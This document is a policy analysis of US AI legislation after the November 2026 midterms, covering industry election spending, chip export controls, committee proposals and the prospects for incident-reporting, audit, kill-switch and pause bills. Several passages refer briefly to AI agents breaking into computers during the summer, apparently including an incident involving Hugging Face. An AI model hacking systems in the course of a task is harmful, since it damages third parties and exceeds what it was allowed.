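Election spending was much larger and more openly divided. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First started months later to oppose it. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

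| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit published these counts before two of Leading the Future's races had a result. The counts make the industry's network look more successful than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

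The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI safety, was running. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. His defeat could have served as a warning to other state legislators, but it also caused problems for the winning side. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In November, voters elected two other state AI lawmakers to the House, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Each had written an AI law in his state, and Public First supported both.

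The industry's most visible defeat came in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". That may be true, but Democrats gained almost everywhere that night, and Graham might have lost even if AI had not been an issue. Guardrails Alliance, one of the smaller pro-regulation groups, spent more than $1 million against a California Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, and a Montana Republican, Aaron Flint, and both lost.

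Winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another main beneficiary of the network, called for federal guardrails on AI.

There is little direct evidence that this money stopped a particular bill in 2026. The frontier safety bills never reached a recorded vote, so nobody can compare members' votes with the support they received. Johnson and Trump also had their own political reasons to resist regulation. Money may still have influenced members earlier, when they decided whether to sponsor a bill or press their leaders for a vote. The industry's opponents also need to win in both chambers and at the White House, so the industry can block a bill by winning in any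 one of them. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### The freeze campaign

In early December, an advocacy group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development. The Associated Press reported that the group has a budget of at least $1 million, which is small compared with the budgets of the election networks. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good laws. He also expects more Republicans to abandon the view that companies should be free to "let it rip".

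The group modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which shows what public pressure can achieve and where it may fall short. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze in October. President Reagan opposed a freeze throughout.

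The nuclear campaigners asked for a freeze by both the United States and the Soviet Union, with each side able to verify the other's compliance. This let them answer opponents who accused them of wanting the United States to disarm alone. Irreplaceable will need an equally clear answer about China to win votes from Republicans who worry about AI but agree with Johnson about the race.

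## What the Congress elected in November 2026 can pass

The election on November 3 sharply reduced the number of Republican votes an AI bill needs. When the 120th Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans will probably win the two undecided seats, which go to runoffs in Louisiana on December 12, and would then have 175. In the Senate, Democrats and the independents who sit with them will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44.

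The table shows how much Republican help Democrats would need if every member voted and no Democrat broke ranks.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 260 | 56 |
| Votes needed to pass a contested bill | 218 | 60 |
| Republicans needed to pass it | None | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed for an override | 30 | 11 |

Overriding a veto would take the votes of about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Members rarely vote to override a president of their own party, and Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes. A Democratic bill on AI could plausibly pass Congress, but it probably wouldn't become law unless Trump wanted to sign it or badly needed something else in it.

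### A permitting law in under three months

The outgoing Congress showed how fast a bill can move when the president supports it. In September, two senators from each party introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and solar farms. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance the bill, Crowell & Moring reported, and passed it 62 to 33 ten days later. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including Chuck Schumer. Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds were the only Republicans to vote against it, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed it on December 3, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

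The act is largely a data center law, although most of its text concerns energy. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) describes power as the biggest obstacle to bringing new AI computing online. The act partly removes that obstacle, which is roughly the opposite of what Sanders's construction moratorium would do.

But it also dealt with one of the complaints behind the moratorium. Data center developers will have to pay for the grid upgrades they need, which could cost them up to $6 billion a year, according to Mint's *What’s in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump’s Desk*. They will also have to report their energy use to the Department of Energy.

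The bill passed because fossil fuel companies, clean energy companies, labor unions and Trump all wanted faster permits. Most House Democrats still voted no. Some argued that the party should have waited until January, when it would have majorities in both chambers and could negotiate better terms. Blum, however, reports that any version was expected to be less likely to pass in 2027. Both views may be right, since a bill that Democrats liked better would have appealed less to Trump. Democrats who want an AI safety law will face the same choice between better terms and a better chance of passage.

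### Chip exports and the defense bill

Sponsors can sometimes avoid that choice by attaching a measure to a bill the president needs. The usual one is the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By early December 2026, negotiators had agreed to add three measures on China's access to AI chips, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

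- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also try to stop Chinese firms from using such chips remotely in overseas data centers.
- The Match Act would have U.S. officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then extend American controls to foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML.
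- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

A similar measure had failed at this stage a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers sell to American companies before foreign ones, but negotiators left it out of the final defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support.

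In 2026, a scandal weakened Nvidia. The New York Times reported on October 29 that U.S. intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the allegations unfounded. Lau and colleagues report that Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on November 12, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to give the approval the measures needed.

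The scandal sped up bills that were already well advanced. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defense bill contained all three measures by early November. Trump had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips.

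Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, and some details were still unclear. Lau and colleagues describe a revised AI Overwatch Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months. Both chambers must still pass the bill. The House approved its own version in July by only 219 to 206, and Senate Democrats blocked debate on theirs that month, partly over the war in Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

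In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. His forecast appeared on the day Scott gave his approval, which he does not seem to have taken into account, so the odds are probably higher now. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending. That is slightly too strong, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020. But Congress overrode him within ten days, which suggests that another veto would gain him little.

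The measures could do harm that takes years to appear. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to restrict commercial satellite exports, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. Chip controls could similarly help Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The op-ed also cites an industry warning that chip-security mechanisms may be infeasible. That warning looks weaker since November 30, when Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers abroad to use its own location-tracking software.

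None of the three measures restricts how American companies train or release models. They would still affect the argument over a pause, because they would slow Chinese developers while American companies paused. Location tracking could also help inspectors verify an agreement with China, though it would not show what a chip was computing.

### Could safety rules take the same route?

Democrats will control the committees that write next year's defense bill. They could put an audit requirement in both chambers' versions, so negotiators wouldn't have to resolve a difference over it. Trump would then have to accept audits or veto military funding.

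Attaching audits to the defense bill would still require the votes of four Republican senators, because opponents can filibuster that bill too. A measure that divides either party can also endanger the whole bill, a risk that helped defeat the 2025 attempt to add an override of state AI laws. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so audits attached to the next one would probably not become law until late 2027, after the summer when Rob Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible.

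A spending bill could come sooner. Government funding expires after December 11, and negotiators were discussing an extension to late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. A March deadline would give Democrats an early chance to bargain. Spending bills are well suited to giving the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, more money and staff, but not to passing a detailed law on audits, and few members would risk a government shutdown over such a law.

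Congress could avoid the filibuster by passing a bill through reconciliation, the budget procedure Republicans used in 2025. But that procedure would exclude most rules on testing and reporting, and Trump could still veto the bill.

### The dispute over an AI committee

Some senators think Congress should first change who writes AI bills. Ruben Gallego asked John Thune and Schumer on September 9 to create a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in the new Congress. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request on September 24, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Luján's committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the existing committees without replacing them. Luján did not say in his letter who would sit on it or exactly which subjects it would cover.

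John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised the idea again during the contest between Schumer and Chris Van Hollen for Senate Democratic leader. Hickenlooper withheld an endorsement and wanted the next majority leader to have a "day one plan for responsible regulation", according to the report WFTV carried. Van Hollen replied on November 22 with a proposal for a joint committee of both chambers. Existing committees would keep working on bills that could pass soon, while the joint committee developed proposals that cut across their subjects. Van Hollen also wanted quicker full Senate votes on bills with broad bipartisan support in committee.

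Schumer won on December 1 and has not said whether he supports a new committee. In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a new committee to protect their jurisdictions.

The Democrats who will run Senate committees have been cautious in public about creating a new committee for AI. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labor, did not immediately endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". The chairs obviously want to keep their power, but they can also argue that a new committee would have to spend its first months hiring, while Maria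 Cantwell, who is in line to succeed Cruz, already has a framework for AI legislation and an experienced staff.

The case for a joint committee is strongest on a subject that no existing committee has clear jurisdiction over. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this case about AI that automates AI research, a danger the think tank considers urgent enough for decisive action. On a joint committee, members of both chambers could agree on one text at the start instead of reconciling two later.

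Earlier select committees have a mixed record of speeding up laws. In April 1977, Speaker Tip O'Neill created a temporary committee to combine the work of several standing committees on President Jimmy Carter's energy plan. The House passed the plan in less than four months, but the Senate, which had no such committee, took until late 1978 to finish. In June 2002, the House created a select committee to write the bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed the bill about five weeks later, and it became law that November. Both committees could send a bill to the floor, and in both cases the president wanted a bill.

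A joint committee on the budget deficit had even greater powers in 2011. Congress promised its plan a vote in each chamber with no amendments and no filibuster, but the committee's 12 members, six from each party, could not agree on one. The faster procedure did not help because they disagreed over taxes and spending.

The House's select committee on China, created in 2023, may be the most useful model for an AI committee. It cannot send bills to the floor, but in March 2024 its leaders introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill two days later without a dissenting vote. The House passed it within a week of that vote, and it became law in April as part of a foreign aid package. An AI committee could work the same way if Cantwell and the relevant House chairs welcomed its bills. If they resented the committee,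 it would probably produce only a report, as the House task force did in 2024.

### The agenda for January

House Democrats have promised to spend their first 100 days mainly on issues other than AI. They plan to vote quickly to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and to restore tax credits for health insurance. They also plan to investigate the Trump administration. Jeffries listed affordability, health care and immigration as the issues voters would be angry about if Congress did nothing, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*.

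A spokeswoman for Schumer told the Associated Press in November that Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and were working on "comprehensive legislation" covering risks to national security, workers and consumers. In 2024, he had left AI to individual committees. A comprehensive bill could offer something to each Democratic faction, but it would also give Republicans more to reject. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee, named AI as one of three legislative priorities, though she thought politics might make it "tricker" than the others, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

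Most of the 2026 bills will probably be reintroduced, including Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the superintelligence ban. Sanders's new chairmanship will be of limited use in passing the ban, because the Senate sent both of his AI bills to the Commerce Committee, where he will need Cantwell to take them up.

The other proposals Crowell & Moring lists include Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, which would set up a process for testing and verifying models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. They also include the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers. Under a law like that, Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI. This approach needs no new federal regulator, which may make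 it easier for Republicans to support, but people could sue only after the damage was done.

Newly elected Democrats will add to the pressure. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and to create an independent safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, favors independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

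Two bipartisan efforts began in November. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, plans to help write bills. When AI systems malfunction, it also wants to use members' contacts in companies and intelligence agencies to quickly find out what happened and inform Congress, though it cannot force anyone to answer. Beyer, California Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy also released an outline for a bill. It is at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which already have full texts, but it has had a Republican partner from the start.

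Democrats can also act without passing legislation. From January their committee chairs can subpoena documents and witnesses, and Trump cannot veto an investigation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects dozens of lawmakers' statements about what they intend to examine. Lau and colleagues report that the subjects include companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee could, for example, demand the internal warnings that OpenAI's leaders reportedly dismissed before the summer's break-ins. Such evidence might persuade some Republicans to support a law requiring companies to report incidents, but the investigation itself would not impose that requirement.

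### The prospects of each kind of measure

The chip controls are the pending measure most likely to become law, possibly before the new Congress meets. Safety rules for American developers are much less likely to pass. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas belonged in a final bill.

Of these, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents has the best chance of passing. It would let them keep building and releasing models, and large developers must already report some incidents to California. Anthropic included incident reporting in its draft bill. The defense bill that House Republicans passed in July would create a program to track AI incidents in the Pentagon's own systems. Extending incident tracking to private companies is a much bigger step, but finding four Republican senators to support it seems realistic. Trump is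 the main obstacle. The White House opposed a Utah bill that included incident reporting, though it might object less to a single national rule. Congress may well pass such a law by the end of 2028, perhaps as part of a larger bill.

An audit law would be harder to pass. Jeffries could lose 42 Democrats and still win a House vote without any Republicans. In the Senate, Democrats need four Republicans. In principle, those could be Hawley, Louisiana's John Kennedy, Cruz and Thune, who have all proposed or negotiated binding duties for developers and did not face voters in November. But Hawley wants mandatory federal testing, Kennedy proposed a kill switch that companies would control, and Cruz and Thune preferred voluntary testing. Cruz said in November that he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, so talks will probably resume. He is likely to ask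 for an override of some state laws in return, which many Democrats would reject.

Congress would also struggle to enact an audit requirement over a veto. Even if all 11 co-sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were Republicans and kept their seats, an override would need about 19 more Republicans. Trump has endorsed outside auditors in a voluntary accord, but an agency that can fine companies for refusing them goes much further. An audit law before 2029 therefore seems less likely than not. Democrats might even send Trump a strong bill that they expect him to veto, to give themselves an issue for the 2028 presidential election.

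A narrow requirement for shutdown controls might do somewhat better. Trump has supported kill switches, and at least one Republican senator, Kennedy, has a bill that would make them mandatory. But the AI Kill Switch Act would also let the government order a shutdown, and Republicans who worry about executive power may object to that. Sponsors could drop that provision to gain votes, but companies would then decide for themselves when to switch off a dangerous model.

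A pause has little chance while Trump is president and might not even pass the House. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the permitting bill, which will help companies build data centers faster. Some of them are leaving Congress, and a member can support new power lines and still want to pause the training of advanced models. But if 46 Democrats in the new House opposed a pause and no Republican backed it, it would get 214 votes, four short of a majority. In the Senate, a pause would need four Republican votes, plus one more for each Democrat who opposed it, and no Republican senator has sponsored one. The permanent ban on superintelligence would face the same obstacles and probably lose more Democrats, because some people who accept a temporary halt oppose a permanent one.

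Outside experts see some room for a deal. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press there was "real dealmaking potential" because the public was paying attention and states were passing their own laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which calls on Congress to protect children and prevent electricity costs from surging. Trump would find it harder to veto reporting duties in a package like that. But the framework also calls for overriding state laws, so Democrats would have to decide how much of it to accept.

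Another serious incident could improve the odds of passage, especially for bills that are ready. The July break-ins led to several proposals and a voluntary accord, but no safety bill had cleared a committee, and the House soon left Washington. The chip measures were already in the Senate's defense bill when the Nvidia scandal grew, and five weeks after the first report they had every approval they needed from congressional negotiators. Reporting and audit bills that clear committee early in 2027 would be in a similar position if AI agents caused serious harm later that year. Without an agreed text, Congress might again do nothing, or pass a hastily written bill.

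A change of mind by Trump would matter more than any incident, because the 30 House Republicans and 11 senators would no longer be needed. He has changed his position before, calling the danger a hoax in mid-September and endorsing outside audits two weeks later. Since the election, though, he has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his name for all AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. His task force is due to report by about February 1. If it recommended a law on incident reports or audits and Trump agreed, Thune and Cruz would have little reason to oppose it.
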